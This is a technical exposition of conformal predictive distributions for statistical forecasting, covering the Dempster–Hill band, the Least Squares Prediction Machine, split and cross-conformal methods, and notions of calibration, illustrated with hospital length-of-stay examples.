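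Approximate calibration, by contrast, requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. If F is any single function inside the Dempster–Hill band, the rank argument shows that the probability that F(Y) ≤ u differs from u by at most the band's thickness, 1/(n+1), for every continuous distribution. The function along the middle of the band has half this error, which is the smallest possible for a rule that ignores the order of the observations, though it leaves a little probability at minus and plus infinity.

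Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2025) argue in *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* that it is generally impossible to guarantee calibrated forecasts of new cases. But if the set of candidate forecasts is small, any forecast in it should be approximately calibrated.

Petej and Vovk's statement that valid predictive distributions must be imprecise is therefore correct if validity means exact calibration, the forecast is not randomized, and the forecaster assumes nothing beyond IID data. A single distribution can still be well calibrated, because with a few hundred cases the unavoidable error is smaller than most users could detect.

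### The only forecast calibrated on its own data

The jump at the new label also produces the band. Allen and colleagues start from in-sample calibration. A procedure that fits a forecast to a list of m labels is calibrated in-sample if, for every list, the forecast is calibrated for a label drawn at random from that list. They prove in an appendix that, even with jumps, a fixed function can be calibrated for a random quantity only if it is that quantity's distribution function. So without objects, the only procedure calibrated in-sample is the empirical distribution, which gives each label on the list probability 1/m.

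Let y(1) < … < y(m) be the labels on the list. By the same counting as in the proof above, F must be at least k/m at y(k) and at most k/m just to the left of y(k+1). Since F never decreases, it equals k/m from y(k) up to, but not including, y(k+1).

The empirical distribution of all n+1 labels, including the new one, is a calibrated forecast of the new label, because exchangeability makes that label a random draw from the n+1 values, given those values. If stays of 2, 3, 5 and 9 days are followed by a stay of 4 days, this forecast rises by 0.2 at each of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The rise at 4 is the jump of 1/(n+1) at the new label that calibration requires. But the forecaster would have to know the new label to compute this forecast.

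The solution is to try every possible value for the new label and keep the whole range of results. For a given y, the function counts the past labels up to y, adds one if the trial value is also at most y, and divides by n+1. Between y(i) and y(i+1) this gives either i/(n+1) or (i+1)/(n+1), which are the two edges of the Dempster–Hill band. The band is therefore the set of values that the one calibrated forecast could take while the new label is unknown. At the n past labels, this interval is half as long as the one given earlier, but the two agree everywhere else.

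### Validity for every assertion

A separate argument for imprecision comes from the theory of lower and upper probabilities. Calibration concerns events of the form "the label is at most y", but people use predictive distributions to assess many other events. Cella and Martin call the coverage of prediction sets weak validity and propose a stronger condition. A forecast that gives each set A of labels an upper probability is strongly valid if

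P(the upper probability of A is at most α, and Y is in A) ≤ α

for every α, every n, every set A and every distribution of the data. They call the set A an assertion about the label. The reasoning is that a user will reject an assertion with a very small upper probability, and the condition limits how often this is a mistake. A similar bound holds for false assertions with a large lower probability, because the lower probability of A is one minus the upper probability of its complement.

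A precise forecast has equal lower and upper probabilities. If it is continuous and calibrated, it meets the condition for one-sided assertions. For example, if F(7) ≤ α and the stay Y is at most 7 days, then F(Y) ≤ α, which happens with probability α. But the condition can fail for assertions such as "between 4 and 5 days".

Cella and Martin note that the true conditional distribution of the new label is strongly valid, so strong validity does not rule out all precise forecasts. They claim that any other strongly valid precise forecast must still depend on the unknown distribution, but say that they could not prove this rigorously. For the condition as stated, a short calculation proves it.

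Suppose we apply any rule that turns four past stays into one probability distribution to stays drawn from some distribution between 0 and 10 days. We choose 100 separate ranges beyond 10 days, such as 11 to 12 days and 12 to 13 days. The probabilities the rule gives to these ranges add up to at most 1, so at least one range receives 1% or less on average across samples. That range can receive more than α = 5% in at most a fifth of the samples.

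Suppose the true distribution puts probability 0.2 on that range and spreads the rest between 0 and 10 days as before. All four past stays are below 10 days with probability 0.8^4, about 0.41. In at least four fifths of these cases, the rule assigns the range a probability of 5% or less, and the next stay falls there with probability 0.2. The probability that all of this happens is at least 0.41 × 0.8 × 0.2, about 0.066, which exceeds 0.05. The same construction works for every n, although the values of α at which it produces a violation shrink roughly as 1/n.

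The Dempster–Hill band does meet the condition. A range that contains M past labels overlaps M+1 gaps, so its upper probability is (M+1)/(n+1). If the new label also falls in the range, then the range contains N = M+1 of the n+1 labels. Given the n+1 values, the new label is one of these N with probability N/(n+1). So the probability that the new label is in the range and the upper probability is at most α cannot exceed α. A precise forecast can't assign probability (M+1)/(n+1) to every range, because the probabilities of neighbouring ranges would add up to more than 1. But any distribution inside the band gives the range probability at least (M−1)/(n+1), so its error rate exceeds the permitted rate by at most 2/(n+1).

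Cella and Martin's definition also allows a small adjustment for discreteness, which lets some precise forecasts pass. In their construction, the adjustment rounds the α inside the probability down to a multiple of 1/(n+1). The Bayesian forecast from their own simulation gives a range the probability (M + G)/(n+1), where G is the prior guess for that range and lies strictly between 0 and 1. This is at most j/(n+1) only if M+1 is at most j, and the argument for the band then applies unchanged. The forecast therefore passes the adjusted test, although its 90% intervals covered Cauchy data only 85.4% of the time. This can happen because the test concerns sets fixed in advance, whereas a prediction interval depends on the data.

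Cella and Martin's method gives a stronger guarantee than their definition requires. It defines the upper probability of a set as the largest conformal p-value of any label in the set. Such upper probabilities are called consonant. If the true label is in a set whose upper probability is at most α, the true label's p-value is also at most α, and a p-value that small occurs with probability at most α. This bound holds even if the user picks the set after seeing the data.

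The drawback is a much wider range of probabilities. Suppose the score is the distance from the average of the other labels, which is one of the suggested scores. For the stays 2, 3, 5 and 9, a postulated stay of just over 7 days has a p-value of 0.8, and one of 4.75 days has a p-value of 1. The probability of a stay longer than 7 days is then between 0 and 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 from the Dempster–Hill band. This seems a poor choice for a user with a few fixed questions, but it may suit one who searches the forecast for surprising claims.

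### False confidence

The false confidence theorem is part of the motivation for strong validity. *Model-free generalized fiducial inference* (Williams, 2023) states that whenever a precise probability distribution expresses uncertainty about an unknown parameter, some false hypothesis receives a probability arbitrarily close to 1, arbitrarily often. The theorem arose from a puzzle in the Bayesian analysis of satellite trajectories.

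Suppose x is a measurement of a parameter θ with standard normal error, and a Bayesian with a flat prior reports a normal distribution centred at x. This distribution gives at most 0.8% probability to any interval of width 0.02, so it always gives more than 99% to the false hypothesis that θ is more than 0.01 from its true value.

This doesn't carry over directly to forecasts. A parameter has a fixed true value, so some fixed narrow range always contains it. A future label varies, and a narrow range fixed in advance usually misses it, so it is correct to give that range a low probability. The calculation with 100 ranges is a better reason to doubt precise forecasts, though the violations become small as n grows.

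Williams nevertheless concludes that prediction needs lower and upper probabilities. Conformal prediction gives a confidence level to its own prediction sets but not to an arbitrary set of labels. To cover arbitrary sets, Williams applies the rank argument to the scores. Each rank has a set of labels that would produce it, so a random rank gives a random set of labels. This set replaces the random gap in Dempster's 1967 construction, and Williams calls the resulting lower and upper probabilities belief and plausibility. When the label is its own score, the random sets are Hill's gaps, and the result is the Dempster–Hill band.

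Williams then selects the maximum-entropy distribution among the precise distributions compatible with the band, which is roughly the one that spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. This distribution has an approximate guarantee: its error as an estimate of the true distribution shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of n, without assumptions about the distribution. Williams considers such a precise approximation essential if imprecise methods are to be widely adopted.

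### How much better another valid method could be

For exchangeable data, no entirely different method can be valid and more informative than the conformal band. Tibshirani and colleagues give a modern proof of the known result that any prediction set with coverage of at least 1 − α under every exchangeable distribution is a conformal set for some score. If the method ignores the order of the past data, the set is an ordinary conformal set of the kind described at the start.

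When the method ignores order, shuffling a list of n+1 cases gives a quick proof. The shuffled list is exchangeable, so the method must cover the last case with probability at least 1 − α. It can therefore miss at most α(n+1) of the cases when each is placed last. If these cases get a score of 1 and the others get 0, a case with score 1 has a p-value of at most α and is left out of the conformal set, while a case with score 0 has a p-value of 1 and is included. The conformal set is therefore identical to the method's own set.

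The result also applies to predictive bands, since a valid band gives a one-sided prediction set at every level. It also means that a method must use the order of the cases to give an informative 90% set from fewer than nine exchangeable cases. With four past stays, for example, the set can exclude every value above the longest one if the second stay was longer than the first, and exclude nothing otherwise. The order of the first two stays serves only as a coin toss. The new stay is the longest of the five with probability 1/5, and the second is longer than the first with probability 1/2, so the set misses with probability 1/10.

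Assuming IID data allows more methods, because a method valid for IID data need not be valid for a shuffled list. Suppose the forecaster chooses a limit of 10 days before seeing any data. If all four past stays are below 10 days, the prediction set is all stays below 10 days, and otherwise it is the whole line. If each stay lasts 10 days or more with probability p, the set misses with probability p(1−p)^4, which is never more than 0.082. The coverage therefore exceeds 90% for every distribution, with only four cases. On a shuffled list of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 30, the method would miss a fifth of the time. At 99% coverage the same method can exclude long stays after 37 cases, while a conformal method needs 99.

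Vovk (2025), in *Set and functional prediction*, shows that such gains are limited. He measures the evidence against a label by an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when the label is the true one, so large values count against the label. Every method valid for IID data has a counterpart valid for all exchangeable data, and on average the first gives at most e (about 2.72) times as much evidence as the second. The average is over the data and over postulated labels drawn from any chosen distribution. No smaller factor holds in general, and the factor in the 10-day example approaches e as n grows. Making the method ignore the order of the past data loses no evidence in the same average sense.

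Vovk's guarantee for ordinary p-values is much weaker. If we allow exceptions for 10% of data sets and 10% of postulated labels, his bound guarantees a conformal p-value below 0.05 only if the rival method's p-value is below about 4 in 100 million. He also calls the bound for upper prediction limits in regression very weak, and leaves open whether the difference between the two classes of method can be exploited in practice. The 10-day method suggests that any useful gain will be in small samples or at very high coverage, where the forecaster has a sensible limit in mind beforehand.

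For exchangeable data, then, the only way to improve on a conformal method is to choose a better score. Tibshirani and colleagues also identify the best score for each distribution of the data. It is one divided by the density of the label given the object, and the conformal method that uses it has the smallest prediction sets on average among all methods valid under exchangeability. The more often a set includes a label drawn uniformly from the whole range of labels, the larger it is on average. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful tests, ranking labels by density is the most effective way to exclude such labels.

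This density is unknown in practice, so forecasters have to estimate it or use a simpler score. The density score also measures how typical a label is, not how large it is, so it produces prediction sets rather than distribution functions. A predictive band needs a score that increases with the label.

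## Using the features of each case: conformal predictive systems

The Dempster–Hill band gives every patient the same forecast because it ranks the labels. A conformal predictive system ranks scores, which measure how large each label is for a case with those features. For example, nine days in intensive care may be long for a mild case and short for a severe one.

### The two requirements

Vovk and colleagues first define a randomised predictive system without using scores. It is a rule that takes n past cases, a new object, a possible label y and a number τ between 0 and 1, and returns a number Q(y, τ) between 0 and 1. The rule must satisfy two requirements.

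One requirement concerns the shape of Q. Q(y, τ) must never decrease as y or τ increases with the other held fixed. The lower edge of the band, Q(y, 0), must tend to 0 as y goes to minus infinity, and the upper edge, Q(y, 1), must tend to 1 as y goes to plus infinity. The limits apply only to the edges because, as in the Dempster–Hill forecast, no single τ has to give both.

The other requirement is validity. If the cases are IID and τ is an independent uniform random number, the value of Q at the true label must be exactly uniform between 0 and 1.

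These requirements extend the uniqueness result for continuous distributions to distributions with jumps. If there are no past cases or objects and the label has a known distribution function F, the only Q that meets them (with values of y taking priority over values of τ in the ordering) is

Q(y, τ) = (1 − τ)·F(y−) + τ·F(y),

which equals F(y) wherever F has no jump.

### From scores to a forecast

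A conformity measure is a rule that scores a case by comparing it with a collection of other cases, whose order must not matter. The label minus a prediction computed from the other cases is a simple example. To evaluate a possible label y, the forecaster adds the new object with the label y to the n past cases, and then scores each of the n+1 cases against the other n. Write α(i) for the score of past case i and α(new) for the score of the new case. The forecast is

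Q(y, τ) = [number of scores below α(new) + τ × number of scores equal to α(new)] / (n+1).

The second count includes the new score itself, so it is at least 1. Vovk and colleagues call this function a conformal transducer. When the score is the label itself, the function reduces to the Dempster–Hill forecast. It is a one-sided version of the p-value used for prediction sets, so a label gets a value near 0 only if it is very small for its object, and a value near 1 only if it is very large.

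Every conformal transducer is valid, whatever the score. The proof is the same as for the Dempster–Hill forecast, with scores in place of labels. Each case's score depends only on that case and the unordered collection of the others. So if y is the true label and we know the n+1 cases but not their order, the new case's score is equally likely to be any of the n+1 scores. The random number τ again spreads Q evenly over the range that tied scores occupy, which makes Q uniform.

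### Independence from one forecast to the next

In online prediction, the forecaster sees each true label after forecasting it and adds the case to the data before making the next forecast. The values of Q at the true labels are then independent as well as uniform, if each forecast uses a fresh τ. The latest value of Q depends only on the latest case, the latest τ, and the unordered collection of earlier cases. Given all three, the earlier cases are still equally likely to have arrived in any order, so the previous value of Q is still uniform. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that all the values are independent.

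Uniformity at each step does not guarantee the right long-run frequencies. Suppose a hospital records four stays, stops collecting data, and predicts that every later stay will fall between the shortest and the longest of the four. This interval covers any one later stay with probability 60%. But because the hospital reuses the same interval, the share of later stays it covers converges to the true probability of that particular interval, which is low if the four stays are similar. For continuous data, the long-run share averages 60% over all possible sets of four stays, but it is below 50% with probability 5/16. If the hospital instead keeps adding patients to its data and always uses an interval whose ranks give it 60% coverage, the long-run share converges to 60%.

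Vovk and colleagues simulated 1,000 online forecasts for labels that depended linearly on a single feature. The running total of the Q values followed a nearly straight line with slope 0.5, as it should for uniform values. Since the theorem guarantees this result, they treat the simulation mainly as a test of their software.

### When the output is not a distribution

A valid Q need not be a distribution function. For example, if the score depends only on the object, Q is still uniform at the true label but does not change with y, so it does not satisfy the limits in the shape requirement.

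More commonly, Q fails because the postulated label y is part of the data. Raising y changes the new case's score and may also change the past scores it is compared with. A past score that rises faster than the new score can overtake it, and Q then falls as y increases.

Vovk and colleagues prevent this by requiring that, for every past case i, the difference α(new) − α(i) increase with y. A past case contributes nothing to Q while its score is above the new one, τ/(n+1) when the scores are equal, and 1/(n+1) once its score is below. As y rises, each past case can move through these stages only in that order, so its contribution never decreases. If the difference also runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, Q has the limits required of a predictive distribution.

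The condition is easy to check if a case's score increases with its own label and never increases with any other case's label. A case's label minus the average label of its K nearest neighbours is one such score.

If the condition fails, Q is still uniform at the true label, so the set of labels with Q between 0.05 and 0.95 still has 90% coverage. But the set may consist of separate pieces, and Q does not give sensible probabilities for events.

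### A nearest-neighbour forecast

Vovk works out the forecast for a score that uses only one neighbour. A case's score is its label minus the label of the other case with the most similar object. Suppose three past patients with severities of 0, 1 and 3 stayed 1, 3 and 4 days, and a new patient has a severity of 1.4.

The new patient's nearest neighbour is the patient with severity 1, who stayed 3 days, so the new patient's score is y − 3. The patient with severity 0 is also closest to the patient with severity 1, so their score is 1 − 3 = −2. The patients with severities 1 and 3 are both closest to the new patient, so their scores are 3 − y and 4 − y.

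The forecast jumps where the new score, y − 3, equals a past score. The past scores are −2, 3 − y and 4 − y, so the jumps are at y = 1, 3 and 3.5. With n = 3, each step of the band has height 1/4.

| Length of stay y (days) | Forecast for F(y) |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 to 1/4 |
| between 1 and 3 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| between 3 and 3.5 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| above 3.5 | 3/4 to 1 |

For example, at a postulated stay of 2 days, the new score is −1 and the past scores are −2, 1 and 2. One past score is lower, so F(2) lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

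A simpler method would leave the new patient out when scoring the old ones. The patient with severity 1 would then have the patient with severity 0 as a neighbour and an error of 3 − 1 = 2 days, and the patient with severity 3 would have an error of 4 − 3 = 1 day. Adding the three errors to the predicted 3 days gives jumps at 1, 4 and 5. This method loses the exact guarantee because it treats the old cases and the new one differently.

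In Vovk's version, a past patient whose nearest neighbour is the new patient produces a jump halfway between the predicted stay and the past patient's actual stay. Vovk explains that the ideal comparison would use the new patient's stay, but because this is unknown, the method uses the prediction and halves the resulting error to compensate. On average only one past case needs this adjustment, so with many cases the two methods give nearly the same band, but the coverage is exact only because of the adjustment.

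### The Least Squares Prediction Machine

Least squares regression fits a linear function of the features to the labels. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the labels, and the weights depend only on the objects. We write h(i, j) for the weight of case j's label in the fitted value of case i. The leverage of case i is h(i, i), the weight of its label in its own fitted value. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is large for unusual objects.

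The Least Squares Prediction Machine (LSPM) uses regression residuals as scores. Its three versions all start from the line fitted to all n+1 cases, including the postulated one. The ordinary residual is the label minus the fitted value. The deleted residual is the label minus the prediction from a line fitted without that case. It equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h is the case's leverage. The studentised residual is the ordinary residual divided by √(1 − h), which puts it between the other two.

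Only the studentised version always gives an increasing function. Suppose nine past patients have severities 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the new patient has a severity of 12, which gives the new patient a leverage of 0.76. If we raise the postulated stay by one day, the line tilts upwards to follow it, so the new patient's ordinary residual rises by only 0.24 days. The line drops at the other end, so the residual of the patient with severity 1 rises by 0.32 days. As the postulated stay grows, that patient's residual eventually overtakes the new patient's, and Q falls by 1/10. The limits are wrong too, since even the upper edge of the band is at most 0.9 when the postulated stay is very long, instead of approaching 1.

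In general, when y rises by one unit, the difference between the ordinary residuals of the new case and past case i changes by

1 − h(new, new) + h(i, new).

The weight h(i, new) is never below −0.5, so this is positive whenever the new case's leverage is below 0.5. Vovk and colleagues show that no higher threshold would guarantee this. The deleted version needs the leverage of every past case to be below 0.5. In the example, the deleted version would fail if the patient with severity 12 were a past patient and the patient with severity 1 were the new one.

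For studentised residuals, the difference changes by

√(1 − h(new, new)) + h(i, new)/√(1 − h(i, i)).

This change cannot be negative. If the labels contained independent noise of equal variance, the correlation between the two cases' residuals would be −h(i, new) divided by √((1 − h(i, i))(1 − h(new, new))). A correlation is at most 1, and rearranging that inequality gives the result. The change is zero or undefined only for degenerate sets of objects, for which the LSPM returns the whole range from 0 to 1 at every y.

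The difference between the studentised residuals is a straight line in y, so each past case has one jump point C(i), where the line crosses zero, and no refitting is necessary. The algorithm computes the weights once, then finds and sorts the n jump points. Between the i-th and the (i+1)-th jump point, the band runs from i/(n+1) to (i+1)/(n+1), so its thickness is 1/(n+1) except at no more than n points. If there are many new objects, the algorithm computes the weights for the past cases only once and uses a standard formula to update them for each new object.

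For the ordinary version, the jump points have a simple form:

C(i) = ŷ(new) + [y(i) − ŷ(i)] × (a factor usually close to 1),

where the predictions ŷ come from the line fitted to the n past cases. All three versions thus approximately take the prediction for the new case and add each past residual to it. In other words, the LSPM is roughly a Dempster–Hill band for the residuals, centred on the new prediction.

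For the three patients of the nearest-neighbour example, the fitted line predicts 2.73 days for the new patient, and the past residuals are −0.43, 0.64 and −0.21 days. Adding these to the prediction gives 2.30, 2.51 and 3.37. The exact jump points of the studentised LSPM are 2.16, 2.38 and 3.38. They differ mainly in that the two patients with high leverage have jump points further from the prediction. These patients pull the line towards themselves, so their residuals understate their typical errors. The LSPM and the nearest-neighbour forecast have valid, equally thick bands, but the LSPM's jump points are closer together because a straight line happens to fit these three patients well.

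### What the guarantee costs when the linear model is right

The LSPM's coverage does not require the linear model to be true. In their paper on kernels, Vovk and colleagues call the IID assumption the hard model, because validity depends on it, and a working assumption such as linearity the soft model, because it affects only efficiency. A forecaster who believes the soft model could forecast from it directly, and might ask how much precision they would lose by using the LSPM instead.

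Vovk and colleagues answer this for labels that are a linear function of the object plus normal noise of constant variance. They compare the LSPM with forecasters, called oracles, who know that this model is true. One oracle has to estimate the coefficients and the noise level from the data, and issues the Student t forecast for regression. For large n, the difference between this forecast and the LSPM at a point t standard deviations from the prediction is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

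[Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)) − φ(t)² − t²φ(t)²/2] / n,

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The variance is largest at the centre, where it is about 0.091/n. With 100 cases, the two forecasts therefore differ by about 0.03 in probability at the centre, and by about 0.015 at the 95% point. This is more than the LSPM's thickness of 0.01 but still small.

If the oracle also knows the noise level, the last term in the brackets drops out, which leaves the variance at the centre unchanged.

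The same formulas hold when Dempster–Hill forecasts are compared with those of oracles who know that the labels are normal and there are no objects. In this sense, the LSPM is as efficient as the Dempster–Hill forecast, and adding the regression loses no further efficiency in large samples. The comparison with the true distribution is less favourable, since the Dempster–Hill forecast's typical error at the median is 0.05 with 100 cases. The LSPM's error has no general limiting distribution if the objects are fixed. In four simulated examples with ten training cases, the LSPM band was closer to the forecasts of the oracles who had to estimate the coefficients than to the true distribution.

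The result assumes that the number of features stays fixed as n grows, and that the objects are bounded and varied enough to identify the coefficients. It is therefore less reassuring for a hospital with 100 patients and 30 features. Vovk and colleagues compare this with the Wilcoxon test, which became popular after Pitman found that it is 95% as efficient as the t-test even when the t-test's normal assumptions hold.

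### Kernels, and a forecast with the wrong shape

When the labels do not depend linearly on the features, the LSPM is still valid but can centre its forecasts on the wrong values. The Kernel Ridge Regression Prediction Machine replaces least squares with kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two objects, and a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from following the data too closely. As with the LSPM, the studentised version always gives an increasing function, and the jump points have an explicit formula. Preparation takes time proportional to n³, and each forecast after that takes time proportional to n².

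Vovk and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases whose labels were sums of sines and cosines of two features, plus noise. With the Laplacian kernel, which can approximate any continuous function, the conformal forecast was close to the Bayesian forecast computed from the true model. With a linear kernel, which makes the method similar to the LSPM, the conformal forecast was in the wrong place.

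However, the kernel method adapts only the location of its forecast to the object. The forecast jumps at roughly the new prediction plus each past residual, so its shape is nearly the same for every object. Vovk and colleagues show this with objects x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and labels drawn uniformly between −x and x. The label of an object at 0 must be 0, while the label of an object at 1 could be anywhere from −1 to 1. With 1,000 training cases, the method's forecasts for these two objects were almost identical.

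The best prediction is 0 for every object, so the forecast is close to the pooled distribution of all labels. About 85% of these lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but the true share in that interval is 100% for an object at 0 and 50% for an object at 1. Coverage is right on average only because the errors for different objects cancel.

This is a serious limitation because many quantities, including the length of intensive care stays, vary more for some kinds of case than for others. Vovk and colleagues suggest scoring a label by its position in the predictive distribution of a flexible Bayesian model, but they note that noise that varies with the object is itself hard to model.

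### Splitting the data

Least squares and kernel ridge regression have formulas that avoid refitting the model for every postulated label, but random forests and neural networks do not. *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2019) therefore studies two methods that need less computation.

The split version fits the model on the first m of the n cases and uses the other n − m only for calibration. If the score is the label minus the prediction, each calibration case gives a jump point

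C(i) = ŷ(new) + [y(i) − ŷ(i)],

and the band rises in steps of 1/(n − m + 1). Suppose the model predicts 8 days for a new patient, there are 99 calibration patients, and their tenth smallest and tenth largest errors are −4 and 7 days. The central 80% interval then runs from 4 to 15 days. It is not symmetric around the prediction because the errors keep their signs, and long stays are further from their predictions than short ones.

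Validity follows from the rank argument applied to the calibration cases and the new case, with the fitted model held fixed. The postulated label no longer affects any past score, so the monotonicity condition becomes very mild. Vovk and colleagues prove that the split version is a randomised predictive system if and only if the score increases with the label and its range of possible values is the same for every object. Without the second condition, the band can have the wrong limits. For example, if the scores of elderly patients could never fall below 0 but a young patient in the calibration set had a score of −1, the lower edge of the band for an elderly patient would never reach 0. The label minus the prediction meets both conditions for any model.

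The forecaster can also divide each error by an estimate of its typical size for that patient. Each jump point is then the prediction plus a past error rescaled for the new patient, so the forecast is wider for patients whose stays are harder to predict. Its shape is otherwise the same for everyone.

Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions*, state the same result for exchangeable data. Each randomised function leaves some probability at minus and plus infinity, which they move to the smallest and largest jump points to obtain a proper distribution. The probability that this distribution's value at the true label is at most u then differs from u by at most 1/(n − m + 1). With 99 calibration cases, the difference is at most one percentage point.

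### Cross-conformal forecasts

To waste less data, the cross-conformal version divides the cases into K parts, or folds. For each fold, the forecaster fits the model on the other folds, and scores both the cases in the fold and the new case with that model. The forecast counts, over all folds together, how many past scores are below the corresponding score of the new case:

Q(y, τ) = [number of past cases scoring below the new case + τ × (number of ties + 1)] / (n+1).

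Every case contributes to both fitting and calibration, and the thickness falls to 1/(n+1).

The guarantee fails because the new case has K scores, one for each fitted model, so there is no longer a single list of n+1 exchangeable scores in which to rank it. The result is approximately an average of K valid forecasts, one per fold, and an average of uniform values is not necessarily uniform.

If the values from the folds were all the same, their average would be uniform. If they were independent, it would concentrate around 0.5. For example, the average of two independent uniform values is below 0.05 with probability 0.005, so a 90% interval would cover the label 99% of the time. Vovk and colleagues report that other researchers observed this overcaution with randomised and unstable algorithms, whose fitted models differ a lot from fold to fold.

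Errors in the other direction are also bounded. An average of valid p-values is at most u with probability at most 2u, however the p-values depend on each other. Applying this bound to both tails shows that a nominal 90% interval covers the label at least about 80% of the time if K is much smaller than n.

Vovk and colleagues compared the two versions on five standard data sets, with least squares, random forests and neural networks as the underlying models. They scored each forecast F with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the squared difference between F(y) and the perfect forecast, integrated over y. The perfect forecast jumps from 0 to 1 at the true label. Lower scores are better. Since the CRPS is defined for a single distribution, they removed the randomness by giving each jump point equal probability. The table shows the median scores with random forests.

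| Data set | Cases | Split | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 506 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Diabetes progression | 442 | 24.23 | 24.33 |
| Yacht resistance | 308 | 0.1615 | 0.1322 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.1681 | 0.1618 |
| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 0.0001259 | 0.0001242 |

The cross-conformal version was better in 11 of the 15 combinations of data set and model. The largest gain was 18%, for the yacht data, the smallest of the sets. For the two large sets, the gain with random forests was below 4%, as expected when there is enough data for both fitting and calibration.

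These figures use the best setting for each method, chosen after seeing the test results, which probably makes the split version look better than it is. Its score depended on the share of data used for fitting and became much worse when that share was very small. The cross-conformal score barely changed with the number of folds, so Vovk and colleagues consider any number from 5 to 10 safe. For the split version, they suggest a calibration set of 100 or 200 cases, since larger sets brought little improvement.

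Both methods were close to calibrated, although the experiments tuned the models on all the training data, which removes even the split version's exact guarantee. However, the split version without randomisation was not calibrated for very small calibration sets. With four calibration cases, its forecast could take only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so its values at the true labels were far from uniform. The cross-conformal version remained close to calibrated even with 100 folds.

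The evidence therefore favours the cross-conformal version for small data sets and stable models, unless the forecaster needs a guarantee of the stated coverage, which results on five data sets cannot provide.

### Dropping the monotonicity condition

The full conformal method uses all the data for both fitting and calibration and keeps the exact guarantee, but it needs a score that meets the monotonicity condition. The Residual Distribution Predictive Systems of Allen and colleagues don't need this condition because they build the band from distributions that increase by construction.

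Conformal predictive systems start from a common forecasting method, which is to fit any regression model, predict the new label, and add each of the model's residuals to the prediction. The forecast gives the resulting points equal probabilities. This method is calibrated on its own data, because the forecast's cumulative probability at a past case's label is the share of residuals no larger than that case's own, which is the rank of its residual divided by the number of residuals.

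The band then comes from trying every possible label for the new case, as in the derivation of the Dempster–Hill band, but with this recipe in place of the empirical distribution. Each trial label produces a proper distribution function, so both edges of the band increase in y, whatever the regression model.

The drawback of the new method is that its band can be thicker than the conformal method's. The conformal method finds its band at y using only the fit in which the trial label is y. The new method takes the extremes over all trial labels, so its band is at least as thick if the model's predictions change continuously with the trial label.

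With least squares the difference is large. For the three patients with severities 0, 1 and 3 and the new patient with severity 1.4, raising the trial stay by one day moves the jump points of the patients with severities 0 and 1 up by 0.015 and 0.004 days, and that of the patient with severity 3 down by 0.017 days. These shifts are small, but the trial stay has no upper limit. As it goes to plus infinity, so do the first two jump points, while the third goes to minus infinity, which leaves F(y) = 1/4 at every y. As the trial stay goes to minus infinity, F(y) becomes 3/4 at every y. The band therefore includes everything from 1/4 to 3/4 at every length of stay, even 100 days. The LSPM's band for the same patients has a thickness of 1/4.

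If stays had to lie between 0 and 100 days, the jump points could move by at most 1.7 days, and the band would be usable. Without such limits, the model must be robust, meaning that one extreme label cannot move its predictions far. Allen and colleagues recommend quantile regression because an outlier barely affects its fitted line. They also propose a "deleted" version, which fits the model, drops the cases with the largest residuals and fits it again. The rule for dropping cases must treat the new case like the others, or the guarantee is lost.

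Splitting the data removes the problem, because the trial label then has no effect on the fitted model. However, Allen and colleagues prove that the band is then identical to the split conformal band with the label minus the prediction as its score. The same holds if both methods rescale the residuals for each object. The new method can differ from the conformal one only when the model uses all the data.

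Allen and colleagues compared the two in that setting, with 100 training cases and 1,000 repetitions. One simulation had a linear relationship and constant noise, and the other had a curved relationship and noise that grew with the feature. They used least squares and kernel ridge regression in both methods, with the deleted version for the new one. They formed prediction intervals from a band by taking the lower end from the upper edge and the upper end from the lower edge, which gives the widest interval the band allows.

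In the linear simulation, all four combinations had coverage close to the stated level, at levels from 50% to 95%. Their interval scores, which combine width and coverage, were very similar, with least squares doing slightly better than kernel regression. In the curved simulation, kernel regression gave shorter intervals than least squares with both methods, because a straight line fits such data badly. With kernel regression, the new method's intervals covered the outcome somewhat more often than stated, particularly at levels near 50%, because its band was thicker. The conformal method did slightly better at most levels.

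The new method therefore offered no advantage in these tests, but they covered only regression models that the conformal method can already handle. It should do better with models for which no suitable conformal score is known, which the simulations did not test. Allen and colleagues regard conformal systems as a sound choice in standard settings and expect the new method to be most useful for small data sets, where splitting the data does more harm.

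Even if accuracy is the same, the difference in thickness may matter to users. The conformal band always has thickness 1/(n+1), which depends only on the number of cases. In the simulations, the new band was thicker for extreme objects, where the model has little data, and thicker for kernel regression than for least squares, because a flexible model is harder to estimate. A thick band can thus be a sign that the forecast for a particular patient is unreliable, which the conformal band never provides. Allen and colleagues caution that further work is needed to establish how well thickness measures this uncertainty.

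## Different meanings of a calibrated forecast

Conformal predictive systems guarantee probabilistic calibration, which means that the forecast function F, evaluated at the true label Y, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A forecast can meet this condition and still be wrong for every particular kind of case. For example, the kernel method assigned a probability of about 15% to a label beyond ±0.5 for an object whose label had to be 0. Forecasting theory has several other definitions of calibration. They differ mainly in which cases they group together before comparing forecasts with outcomes.

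All of these meanings concern the joint distribution of F and Y. F is random because it depends on the past data and the new object, so a "case" here means one run of the whole procedure. Calibration does not depend on how the forecaster arrived at F. Gneiting and Resin (2021) attribute this principle to the statistician Philip Dawid in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*.

### Auto-calibrated and ideal forecasts

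A forecast is auto-calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same forecast F, the labels follow F:

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

Users can read the probabilities in such a forecast as frequencies. If a hospital issues the same forecast for many patients, with F(4) = 0.5 and F(9) = 0.75, then half of those patients stay at most four days and three quarters stay at most nine.

A forecast is ideal relative to a body of information A if it is the true distribution of the label given that information:

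F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | A) for every y.

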